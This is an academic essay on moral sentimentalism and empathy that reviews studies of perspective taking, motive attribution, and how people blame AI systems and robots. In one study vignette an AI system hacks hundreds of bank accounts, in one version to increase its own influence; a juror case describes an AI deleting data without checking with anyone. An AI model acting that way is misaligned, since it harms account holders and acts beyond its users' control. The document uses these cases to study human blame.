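We also approve of acts that show no warmth. Hume's borrower does right when he repays an enemy, and so does a judge who rules for a rich bully against a likeable debtor because the law requires it. Kauppinen argues that a person incapable of empathy could still want to be good and act on that desire. He adds that he does not want people to leave his belongings alone merely because he would be upset to lose them.

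Slote replies that we are averse to causing even slight distress, so empathy can explain both why it is wrong to rob the rich and why it is less serious than robbing someone who needs the money. But Baier points out that distress is a poor measure of wrong. A rich man may hardly suffer from a theft, while someone whose love is not returned may suffer a great deal without having been wronged. We also cannot tell by empathy what belongs to whom, so the spectator needs to know the rules of property before she can recognise a theft.

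Cold but just people fare better under Slote's test of right action than under his account of approval. In *Sentimentalist Virtue Ethics*, Frazer and Slote explain that an act is morally all right as long as it does not show a lack of empathic concern. The judge may therefore have done nothing wrong. But people often go further and admire such a judge, and Slote's account of approval does not explain why.

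Self-control raises a similar problem. Baier suggests that good nurses might be unable to work if they really felt what their patients feel. Slote discusses nurses exhausted by empathy. He excuses a young nurse the first time this happens, but thinks that a caring person will then learn to ration her involvement. His account explains why self-control serves caring, but not how a visitor can admire a nurse's calm in an emergency when the nurse has put her warmer feelings aside to work.

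### Frazer's case for Smith

In a paper for a symposium on Slote's book, Frazer sides with Smith. He notes that Slote himself calls disapproval discordant as well as cold. If Slote stopped describing approval and disapproval as warm and cold, and kept the idea of discord, he would come close to Smith's view that we approve when our feelings agree with the agent's. Empathic concern would then be one of many feelings a spectator could find proper. She could approve of the judge's firmness by imagining herself in his position and finding that she would want to be firm too.

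Smith's spectator can also decide between people when she cares about both. Frazer takes an example from Smith's lectures, in which a man picks an apple and someone else takes it. We can empathize with both men and still not know who should have it. Smith thinks an impartial spectator can share the picker's expectation of keeping his apple, but not the other man's wish to take it. The example doesn't settle harder cases, such as a starving thief, but the spectator can at least ask whose feelings she can share impartially.

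Frazer thinks Slote also neglects the results of actions. Slote says that a negligent driver can be criticized because he lacked empathic concern. But every negligent driver lacks this concern, so Slote's account, unlike Smith's account of resentment, does not explain why we react more strongly to those who hit somebody.

Slote passes over Smith because Smith treats approving of conduct as already judging it proper. On that view, explaining what "right" means by appealing to approval would be circular. Frazer replies that Smith was asking a psychological question about how people judge, not defining moral words. This defends Smith well but leaves Slote's question about meaning unanswered.

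Slote also argues that agreement in feeling is neither sufficient nor necessary for approval. A visitor who would have gone home early herself may share the feelings of a nurse who does so, yet disapprove of those feelings in both of them. She may also admire a nurse who stays all night, though she would never feel so strongly herself. In Roughley and Schramme's collection, Karina Derpmann replies that the relevant agreement is with an impartial spectator. This handles the case of the nurse who leaves early well, but to explain the visitor's admiration for the nurse who stays, Smith also needs his point that we judge difficult conduct partly by what most people manage.

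### Prinz against empathy

Slote's critics so far mostly doubt that approval consists of shared warmth. Prinz, although also a sentimentalist, goes further and denies that moral judgement needs empathy at all. He thinks moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, which we learn to feel towards types of action. Once we classify an act as stealing, we are angry without having to imagine what the victim feels. The victim of a pickpocket may not even have noticed the theft. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it, and they can be outraged at a crime against themselves, when there is nobody else to empathise with.

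Prinz also thinks that children could learn to judge without empathy. When parents punish a child for hitting someone, the child feels fear, sadness or shame, and later imitates the parents' anger. Psychopaths lack empathy, but they also feel unusually little fear and sadness, which might explain why they learn moral rules badly. Passos-Ferreira's *In defense of empathy* replies that empathy is crucial to developing moral agency. The example of psychopaths cannot settle the disagreement, because they have both deficits.

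He also claims that empathy is a bad guide. He cites research in which jurors gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional, and brain-imaging research in which white and Chinese participants responded more to pain in their own group. People who empathised with one patient let her move up a waiting list ahead of others who had waited longer. He prefers concern, which does not require us to share a feeling. We can worry about a drug addict who is enjoying himself, while empathy might make us feel his pleasure.

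Prinz's examples are convincing evidence that not every moral judgement needs empathy, but they do not remove the need to judge motives. The visitor can be angry at once about a theft, but to consider it theft she has to believe that the person who took the purse knew it was not his. If he mistook it for his own, her anger is misplaced.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept that empathy is biased but argue that reason can partly correct the bias, because we can choose whose feelings to imagine. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) also objects that moral competence involves more than making judgements, so empathy could matter even if judgements did not require it.

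### Kauppinen on where moral attitudes come from

Kauppinen agrees with Prinz about uncorrected empathy. In his example, a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin, and the rich man brushes past. Anyone who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man, but anyone who empathises with the rich man may resent the beggar. To avoid endless quarrels, people learn to empathise more with strangers and less with friends, much as Hume's general point of view requires. But Kauppinen agrees with Smith that the feelings we need to share are chiefly resentment and gratitude.

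Some evidence suggests that people can adjust their feelings like this. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. Those asked beforehand to respond like detached scientists reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. A later study found a similar effect that lasted five months. But detachment is not the same as impartial sympathy, as Kauppinen acknowledges, and the researchers did not ask participants for moral judgements. Cameron's *Empathy regulation, prosociality, and moral judgment* reviews more recent research on how people's motives lead them to regulate their empathy, including cases where victims have competing needs.

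Prinz objects that people rarely take up an impartial point of view. Kauppinen's *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* (2009) had already proposed a theory that can allow for this. Kauppinen argues that disapproval is moral because of how it characteristically arises. For example, Paul helps John move house, and John later refuses to help Paul because he would rather watch television. We imagine how any informed and unbiased person would feel in Paul's place, find that they would be angry, and so disapprove of John.

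Kauppinen does not claim that we go through this every time. Some judgements are "hot", meaning immediate emotional reactions, and others are "cold", meaning that we apply a rule. But he argues that both kinds depend on impartial sympathy. A person who condemns a tax evader by rule can still be making a moral judgement, as long as she sometimes judges by impartial sympathy or learned from people who do. Kauppinen contrasts her with Bob, who is outraged whenever someone beats him at bingo and expects everyone to share his outrage. Kauppinen says that Bob is not moralising, because he never considers how things look from anyone else's position.

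This is a good answer to Prinz's examples of judgements without empathy. It is less clear that Bob needs sympathy to correct his bias. A follower of Kant might correct his by asking whether everyone could act on his principle, without feeling anything for anybody. Kauppinen replies that such a person either has missed the point of morality or is tacitly drawing on sympathy, but he admits that this leads to a wider dispute about reason. The claim about origins is also hard to test. A rule against theft could have begun with impartial sympathy, or with property owners who were angry on their own behalf and taught their children to be angry too.

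Kauppinen's procedure also depends on a prior judgement about the agent. He says that if Paul is mistaken about John's motive, we should ignore Paul's belief and imagine the situation as it would look to someone who knew the facts. In practice, we have to rely on what we believe the facts are. If we know that John had hurt his back and was too proud to admit it, we will not share Paul's anger. But if the visitor at the hospital mistakenly believes that the frightened nurse stayed out of kindness, the visitor will share the patient's gratitude, and being impartial will not correct the mistake.

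## How accurately people imagine one another's minds

Smith expects the nurse to learn how a donor's situation would feel by imagining herself in it, and most people share his confidence. Psychologists use the term "perspective taking" for deliberately imagining another person's point of view. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told each of 336 online workers about one of eight tests of how well people understand others. About 68 per cent predicted that people would do better if they imagined the other person's point of view, and only 16 per cent predicted that they would do worse. Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent improvement from perspective taking.

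### Imagining and asking

In the first 15 experiments, 1,476 people judged strangers from photographs or short videos. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in 24 faces or postures, chose a word to describe 36 pairs of eyes, separated real smiles from fake ones in 20 clips, or decided which of ten people were lying. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told another to imagine being the person they were judging. The second group scored slightly lower overall, by 0.26 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 57 students averaged 19.1 correct faces out of 24 without the instruction and 17.9 with it. But the effect was inconsistent. On the smile task, the instruction lowered scores in one experiment and raised them in another.

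A photograph of a stranger may give people too little information to imagine what that person is thinking. In the next nine experiments, 1,132 people mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or someone they had just met. They guessed how much the other person would like certain films, jokes, works of art or activities, and the researchers compared these guesses with the person's own ratings. People told to take the other person's perspective made guesses slightly further from the truth, by 0.16 standard deviations, although two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference. Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations. This small effect is better evidence that the instruction does not help than that it does harm.

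For the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exact answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.9 |
| Wrote for five minutes about a day in the partner's life, imagining being the partner | 4.0 |
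| Asked the partner about half of the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 |
| Asked the partner about all of the statements | 8.6 |

As expected, asking worked best, though it helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. Surprisingly, people did not notice how much it helped. Those who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who had only imagined, and on average people thought they had got about 14 answers right when they had got about six. Epley and Eyal's review *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019) also recommends asking as the most widely effective method, and concludes that perspective taking improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

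Perspective taking did have other effects. People tried harder to see things from the other person's side and, in the tests with strangers, took longer to answer. Earlier research that Eyal and colleagues cite found that it makes people feel more empathy for the other person and see themselves as more like that person. In the negotiation experiments of *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025), players who followed an instruction to take the others' perspectives approached more of them and made more generous offers, but did not get into more coalitions or earn more.

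Together, these effects should worry a follower of Smith. If the nurse imagines being the caterer, she may come to feel they are alike and think better of him without learning anything about why he gave.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a test that is closer to ordinary life. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People’s Minds*. Researchers film someone having a conversation or answering questions. That person then watches the film and reports what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Other people watch the same film, which is stopped at those moments so they can write down what they think the person was thinking or feeling. The guesser is sometimes the other person in the conversation and sometimes a stranger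 who sees only the film.

Independent judges then compare each guess with the report. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, the judges gave no points if the content was different, one if it was similar and two if it was essentially the same. The final score is the percentage of possible points earned. Suppose the nurse watches a film of the caterer and makes ten guesses, for which she could earn 20 points. If one guess is essentially the same as the caterer's report and two others are similar, she earns four points, or 20 per cent.

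In a 2011 Meet Innovators interview, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes put average empathic accuracy at about 20 per cent for two people who have just met and 30 per cent for close friends, compared with a baseline of about 5 per cent. He said married couples do as well as friends or slightly better, and that the upper limit seems to be around 60 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives a range of 25 to 35 per cent, and adds that accuracy tends to decline over a long marriage. In the couples study, men scored only about 20 per cent when they guessed their partners' thoughts.

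These figures may make the nurse's task look harder than it is, because a passing thought can be about almost anything, whereas she may have to choose between only three or four plausible motives for a donation. But the people in Ickes's experiments could watch and listen to the person they were judging, while the nurse has only a name on a board.

People seem to be much better at recognising intentions. In *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, 24 people correctly inferred a stranger's intention about 89 per cent of the time and their partner's about 91 per cent. We cannot compare these percentages directly with Ickes's, since his participants have to describe a thought in their own words. But we should expect this contrast if an action shows what someone is trying to do more clearly than why, as with the two donors, who both plainly intended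 the hospital to have the money.

Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, review what makes people better at Ickes's test and find good evidence that it helps to know the person, to have accurate general beliefs about people of that kind, and to use what the person says. Speech matters more than many people expect. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe an earlier experiment in which people who only heard the conversation did about as well as people who also saw it, and both groups did much better than people who saw the film with the words made unintelligible. In another experiment, even people who had only a written transcript did better than people who watched without sound.

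Hodges and Kezer also tested general beliefs by asking 326 white American students to guess the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East in filmed interviews. The researchers expected students who relied on stereotypes to do worse, because they thought the stereotypes would be hostile and false. Those students did better, perhaps because their stereotypes were less negative than expected. In an earlier study, people who relied on stereotypes were also better at guessing the thoughts of new mothers, whom people often correctly guessed to be tired and in love with their babies.

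This supports Smith's claim that we can judge a bereaved stranger by what bereaved people usually feel, and Hume's claim that experience of people in general teaches us about individuals. It also confirms that a spectator can be right about someone without considering him as an individual. The psychologist Lee Cronbach criticised earlier tests of empathy on this ground in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident may correctly guess how one of them will rate himself without imagining his point of view.

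Trying harder to read other people has mixed results. In the third study in Klein and Hodges's *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, paying people for accuracy improved both men's and women's scores and removed the difference between them. But Hodges and colleagues report that in other studies motivation did not help, or even reduced accuracy. Accuracy also depends on what people want to find. In one study, people became worse at reading their partners when the conversation turned to how attractive the partner found others, presumably because they preferred not to know.

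Ickes's test has two limits. First, it may not measure a general ability. In a rival method, people turn a dial to show how good or bad they think someone on film is feeling from moment to moment, and researchers compare these ratings with the person's own. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both methods, and scores on the two were unrelated. Second, the correct answer is whatever the person on film reports. If the caterer wrongly believes that he gave out of kindness, a nurse who guesses "kindness" gets full marks. This may also help explain why words are such a good guide in these experiments, although Hume ranked them below actions as evidence of character. The people on film had little reason to lie, and the researchers were testing guesses about their thoughts rather than their motives.

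### Mistaking one's own mind for another's

Smith held that we can judge other people's faculties only by our own, and the experiments show how strongly people rely on their own tastes when predicting someone else's. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, 92 students predicted how much someone they had just met would like 18 works of art. Among students given no special instructions, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the other person's real tastes, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.52 with the students' own tastes. For jokes, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.31.

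People also find it hard to ignore what they know. Eyal and colleagues used a puzzle in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the room. Vicki should look in the blue container first, but adults who know where the violin is give some probability to the red one. In one experiment with 80 students, they gave the red container 39 per cent on average, or 28 per cent if they had first tried to see things as Vicki would. Across four experiments, perspective taking reduced this mistake by 0.28 standard deviations. Perspective taking can therefore improve a judgement when the error comes from people's own knowledge.

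A spectator needs this skill to judge the mother who wrongly believes her son has drowned. Spectators can learn to do this better. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, people who knew a message was sarcastic tended to assume that a less informed reader would also notice the sarcasm. They made this mistake less often after learning how readers actually understood such messages. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (2025) reports that practice at seeing things from another position can remove a self-centred bias in a visual task. Researchers do not yet know whether practice does the same for opinions and emotions.

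Projection can be accurate, however. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them. In several of their own experiments, telling some people to assume agreement did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Hume's theory would lead us to expect roughly this. If two minds are alike, using one as a model for the other works well, and a spectator who tries to correct for differences may correct too much.

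### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

Spectators are least likely to be impartial about their enemies. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked members of rival groups why each side fought. American Democrats and Republicans rated how much either their own party or the other was motivated by love of its own members and by hatred of its opponents. Israelis and Palestinians answered similar questions about support for violence on both sides. The table gives the average ratings, which are comparable only within a row.

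| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hatred | Other side: love | Other side: hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought that love motivated their own side more than hatred did, and that the reverse was true of their opponents. But the Palestinians rated love and hatred almost equally when explaining their own side's violence. In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who most strongly attributed Palestinian violence to hatred were less willing to negotiate or to vote for a peace deal, though these correlations were modest.

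Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor* reports a possible explanation from Liane Young, one of the researchers: we often see members of our own group caring for one another, but see our rivals only at moments of heated conflict. This fits Hume's account of inference, because each side would be reasoning from the signs available to it, and those signs would mislead both.

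Waytz and colleagues also tried to change these judgements. In a study of another 331 Democrats and Republicans, they offered some participants money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Participants without the offer rated their opponents' hatred at 5.27 and their love at 3.89. Those offered money rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. They also became slightly more hopeful that the parties could settle their differences.

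The experiment does not quite show that payment made people more accurate, because nobody had an independent measure of what motivated either party. Waytz and colleagues themselves use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way rather than an error. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted a kinder answer. Still, the result suggests that people could reach a less harsh verdict, and that many who reached the harsher one did so without much thought.

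Members of each party explain its conduct more kindly than its opponents do, so somebody is probably mistaken. It may not be the opponents, because people can also deceive themselves about their own motives. Hatred is also sometimes real. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties in games where they could spend money to help their own group or hurt another. They found that hatred could play an important part, depending on how hostile the groups were, what kind of harm was possible and whether the conflict was about morality.

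The basic asymmetry has replicated well. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found it in two samples of 635 and 641 American partisans, and again when 500 people from the second sample answered the same questions three months later. The effect was at least as large as in the original American study. People who felt more threatened by the other party attributed worse motives to it, but did not attribute better motives to their own. The feeling of threat may not have come first, since someone who thinks his opponents hate him has a reason to feel threatened. Hughes and Stewart did not repeat the experiment with payment, so the result of that experiment still comes from a single study.

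### Whether the tests are fair to Smith

None of these experiments tested whether approval arises through sympathy. A nurse who misreads the caterer may still come to approve of him as Hume or Smith describes, by sharing the patients' pleasure or by finding that she would feel as he seems to feel. The low scores are therefore evidence against the belief that people who approve of a motive have usually identified it correctly, but not against the sentimentalists' explanation of approval.

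Smith could object that the experiments measured the wrong kind of accuracy. His spectator judges whether a feeling suits its cause, which nobody in these experiments had to do. Someone who can't guess which paintings a stranger likes may still see that it is absurd to fly into a rage over a spilled drink. This is a good defence of our general judgements about which feelings are proper, but a weaker defence of judgements about a particular person, since the nurse can't compare the donor's feeling with her own until she knows what he feels. The objection also implies that such experiments can't test the spectator's judgement of propriety, because the researchers have no self-report to check it against.

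Smith's other defence is that his spectator first gathers the facts. He thought we sympathise only slightly with grief until we know its cause, and most of the first 15 experiments showed people a face or a posture with no cause at all. A 2017 study described by Eyal and colleagues strongly supports him. People guessed how someone else felt about a series of emotive pictures, and those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched the other person's face, although people tended to overestimate how well they could read faces. This supports Smith's claim that sympathy comes mainly from seeing the situation, and counts against theories on which we catch the feeling itself. Eyal and colleagues also found that telling people to copy the expressions they saw, or to empathise with the person in the photograph, did not significantly improve accuracy.

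Knowing the situation is enough only if the two people would react to it in much the same way. A sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold does not find out what it is like to have been blind from birth. The couples in the later experiments already knew a great deal about each other, and telling them to imagine being their partners still did not measurably help. Smith can fairly reply that the people who received no instructions were also trying to work out what their partners thought, and may have imagined being them unprompted. The experiments therefore show that an instruction to imagine does not help, but not how well people would do if they never used their imaginations.

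Smith's spectator can also ask people about themselves. This worked for the couples because they could easily report their opinions and had no reason to hide them. A donor may not know his own motive, and if he does, he may lie about it. Eyal and colleagues had 81 people judge whether ten speakers were telling the truth. The participants were right about 4.9 times without instructions and 4.8 times when they imagined being the speaker, which is no better than guessing. If the nurse suspects the caterer, she will probably learn more from the list of companies bidding for the contract than from his face or his answers.

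## How people judge the motives of machines

Hume and Smith both relied on the likeness between human minds to explain how people judge each other's motives. That likeness is missing or doubtful when the agent is a robot or another artificial intelligence (AI) system. Psychologists have nevertheless found that people readily answer questions about what such a system knew, wanted or deserved.

### A robot that knew

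In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans one short story each about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and he either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions the season is dry and many people fall ill, while in others rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether he knew he would pollute the water, and whether he wanted to.

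People ascribed about as much knowledge and desire to Jarvis when he was a robot as when he was an employee or a company. They judged the action wrong if he knew about the pollution, whichever he was, and mostly excused it if he did not. Whether he knew also had by far the largest effect on blame.

The answers about knowledge are weaker evidence than they seem, because people had already read in the story what Jarvis knew. They mainly had to remember it and be willing to say that a robot knows things. The answers about desire are more informative, because the story never says that Jarvis wants to pollute anything. People were more willing to infer this desire when Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do, but the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale for every agent. They were about as reluctant to say that the robot wanted to do harm as they were to say it of the man.

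### Suspecting an ulterior motive

An ulterior motive is a hidden and usually selfish one. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested whether people suspect such motives in an AI that enforces moral rules. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or an executive in charge of upholding its ethical standards. On a seven-point scale of ulterior motives, they rated the AI 3.02 on average and the executive 4.36. They also thought better of the bank when it used the AI, and their lower suspicion of the AI helped to explain why.

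Participants had read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits. The executive therefore stood to gain from a lax check, while the AI had no salary. Smith would expect spectators to notice this difference. The experiment does not show that people would suspect an AI less than a human who had nothing to gain.

In another experiment, 601 people read about a maker of athletic shoes. Half learned that the AI or executive checking its factories had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

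| What people read | Ulterior motives: AI | Ulterior motives: executive | Willingness to buy: AI | Willingness to buy: executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about past conduct | 2.89 | 3.64 | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| A record of putting money first | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The bad record did not remove the AI's advantage, although Nyilasy and colleagues had expected it to. It did raise suspicion of the AI by nearly two points, at least as much as it raised suspicion of the executive, and it made people less willing to buy the shoes by almost the same amount in both cases. People seem to have treated the AI's past conduct as a sign of its motives, much as Hume says they do with one another. However, the description came close to stating the motive, and people can be less willing to buy a company's shoes without blaming its AI.

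People may also generalize more from a machine's conduct than from a person's. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that when one AI acted immorally, people thought worse of AIs in general. When a human assistant acted immorally, they thought worse of human assistants but not of all humans.

Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 people whether an AI or a man called Everett would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. They answered on a scale from 0 for Everett to 100 for the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing moral rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People leaned slightly towards Everett even for applying rules, so the preference for AI in the earlier experiments looks less general. When asked to explain their answers, 35 per cent of the rule-applying group mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent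 of the other group.

### Whether the motive changes the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came close to testing whether an AI's motive affects how much people blame it for the same act. In their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions. In the first, Henry orders the hacking. In the second, he asks only for money, and the AI chooses to get it by hacking. In the third, he mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides that money would increase its own influence. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 100.

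| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: Henry | Blame: AI | Blame: Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI seeks influence for itself | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful means than when it followed an order. But they blamed it equally whether it was trying to carry out Henry's request or to gain power. They may not have been paying close attention to the details, since they also blamed Henry as much for mentioning his campaign as for asking the AI to make money. Carro and Lagnado did not compare a human who hacks for someone else with one who hacks for himself. People might ignore that difference too when the crime is so serious.

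Participants also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome when it had chosen the crime itself (69) than when Henry had ordered it (52), although the AI carried out the hacking in every version.

In a further experiment with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles. When the AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack the accounts, his blame rating was 93.9, compared with 73.8 for the AI that had made the same choice. When one explicitly ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, Henry's rating was about 87 in either role, while the AI's was 57.3 for giving the order and 47.5 for obeying it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer than an AI to refuse.

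### Whether blame follows the outcome

Bad luck makes people blame a human agent more, but Stuart and Kneer found the opposite for their robot. When it knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the neighbours fell ill than if the rain protected them. They also blamed it less than the employee or the company whenever there was harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. This is plausible, but the difference between the robot's two outcomes was only just statistically significant, and Stuart and Kneer didn't ask participants how much they blamed anyone other than Jarvis.

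*How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, reports dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Its main finding is that people judge machines mostly by the harm they cause, and humans by both harm and intention. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo explains that people are therefore harsher on machines in accidents, such as when an excavator digs up a grave. They give a human driver more credit for having meant no harm.

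Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, measured this with 625 British participants. Each read nine scenarios about Alice, whom the researchers described either as a human or as a machine, and rated the harm (H), intention (I) and wrongness (W) of what she did. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the equations that best predicted wrongness were

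H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

For an action with a harm of 0.4, raising the intention from 0 to 1 adds 0.372 + (0.226 × 0.4), or about 0.46, to the wrongness of a human's action, but only about 0.28 to a machine's. Intention therefore still counts for machines, at roughly 60 per cent of its weight for humans. In a pure accident, where intention is 0, harm has a weight of 0.334 for the machine and 0.204 for the human.

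When Zhang and colleagues described the machine as able to plan and act, people judged it more like they judged the human. Describing it as able to feel made no consistent difference. This is surprising if Smith is right that we can fully resent only something that feels, though the participants rated wrongness, not whether the machine should suffer for what it did.

The two groups of researchers may disagree partly because Stuart and Kneer stated what the robot knew, whereas Hidalgo's participants had to judge for themselves how intentional an action was. People may judge a machine by its state of mind when they know it and by the harm when they do not. The type of case also matters. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed a robot more than a human for the same moral advice. Average blame for recommending inaction was 5.26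 for the robot and 3.39 for the human.

### Who takes over the machine's share

Carro and Lagnado's results give little support to the idea that people want a human to answer for real harm and so will blame a machine less when a suitable human is available. The researchers added a developer who had released the AI despite tests showing that it could help attack banks. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, people rated the developer's blame at 77.8 and the AI's at 49.2, which was about the same as the AI's rating before the developer was added.

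Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when people cannot assign any fault to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI, which produces text, speech or other content on request. Each juror judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself.

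About 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault for carelessness, because it deleted data "without checking with anyone first". Since none of the four cases involved an intention to do harm, the experiment cannot show whether a bad motive would have increased the AI's share. It does show that some people will blame an AI without supposing that it had a bad motive.

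Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this shift would occur even if jurors only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. The victim or the user received more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent. One juror, for example, had given 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Proportional scaling would have raised the victim's share to about 12 per cent, but the juror raised it to 25. Some jurors did move the AI's fault to a human, but not always to one who had helped to make or supply the AI.

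### Belief, fiction or a helpful answer

The simplest explanation of these results is that people literally believe machines know and want things. Stuart and Kneer tested this by asking participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it or was aware of it. If people were speaking metaphorically about the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the more cautious phrase. They did not prefer these more for the robot than for the employee or the company.

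This counts against the idea that people speak metaphorically about what artificial agents know, but not against the idea, which Stuart and Kneer also discuss, that people treat these agents like characters in fiction. A reader who says that Sherlock Holmes knew the murderer's name does not put "knew" in quotation marks. Jarvis the employee is also fictional, so readers who accepted the story would ascribe the same knowledge to him and to the robot.

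People may also talk about a machine's motives because this helps them predict what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, which Dennett called the intentional stance, as treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Habit probably contributes too. *LLMorphism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are artificial, and suggests that fluent language strengthens the tendency.

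Nguyen and colleagues had jurors rate how capable the AI systems they used in their own lives were of planning and self-control, and of feeling pain and pleasure. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much fault the jurors gave the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was reliably different from zero. Blaming a machine therefore does not seem to require much belief in its mind, though the jurors did not rate the AI systems in the stories.

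Finally, people may ascribe a motive only because a researcher has asked them to rate one. Nyilasy and colleagues' scale had no option for people who thought the question made no sense. Nguyen and colleagues let jurors say that the AI had no fault at all, and most jurors said so in both cases. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment, most unprompted comments about motives denied that an AI has selfish ones. Overall, the evidence fits people speaking "as if" machines had motives better than it fits a settled belief that they do.

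### The limits of written stories

In almost all these experiments, participants read short stories that described what the machine did and often what it knew or why it acted, so they had little need to infer its motive. Stuart and Kneer accept that their participants may have imagined a futuristic, human-like robot. Their experiment also predates the wide use of chatbots, which almost half of American adults had used by June 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues. People who have used chatbots might judge Jarvis differently.

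Blame ratings are also a poor guide to what participants felt. Sentimentalists hold that blame involves something like resentment, but none of these researchers measured whether participants were angry with the machine. In Carro and Lagnado's three versions, ratings of the AI's blame rose and fell with ratings of how much it had caused the loss. A participant who rated its blame at 73 out of 100 may have resented it or only been identifying what had gone wrong, as a mechanic does when blaming a faulty valve.

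## Whether a machine can have a motive that a spectator understands

Suppose the hospital receives another £1,000, this time from an AI system that manages a charitable fund and decides for itself where the money goes. The nurse may be ready to say why the system gave, as people were in the experiments, but that does not mean she understands its motive. Understanding a motive can mean being able to infer it from what the agent does, being able to imagine having it, or seeing that it makes the agent a fit object of gratitude or resentment. Someone can have the first kind of understanding without the other two. A beekeeper, for example, may know what will make his bees sting, yet be unable to imagine their alarm and think it silly to resent them.

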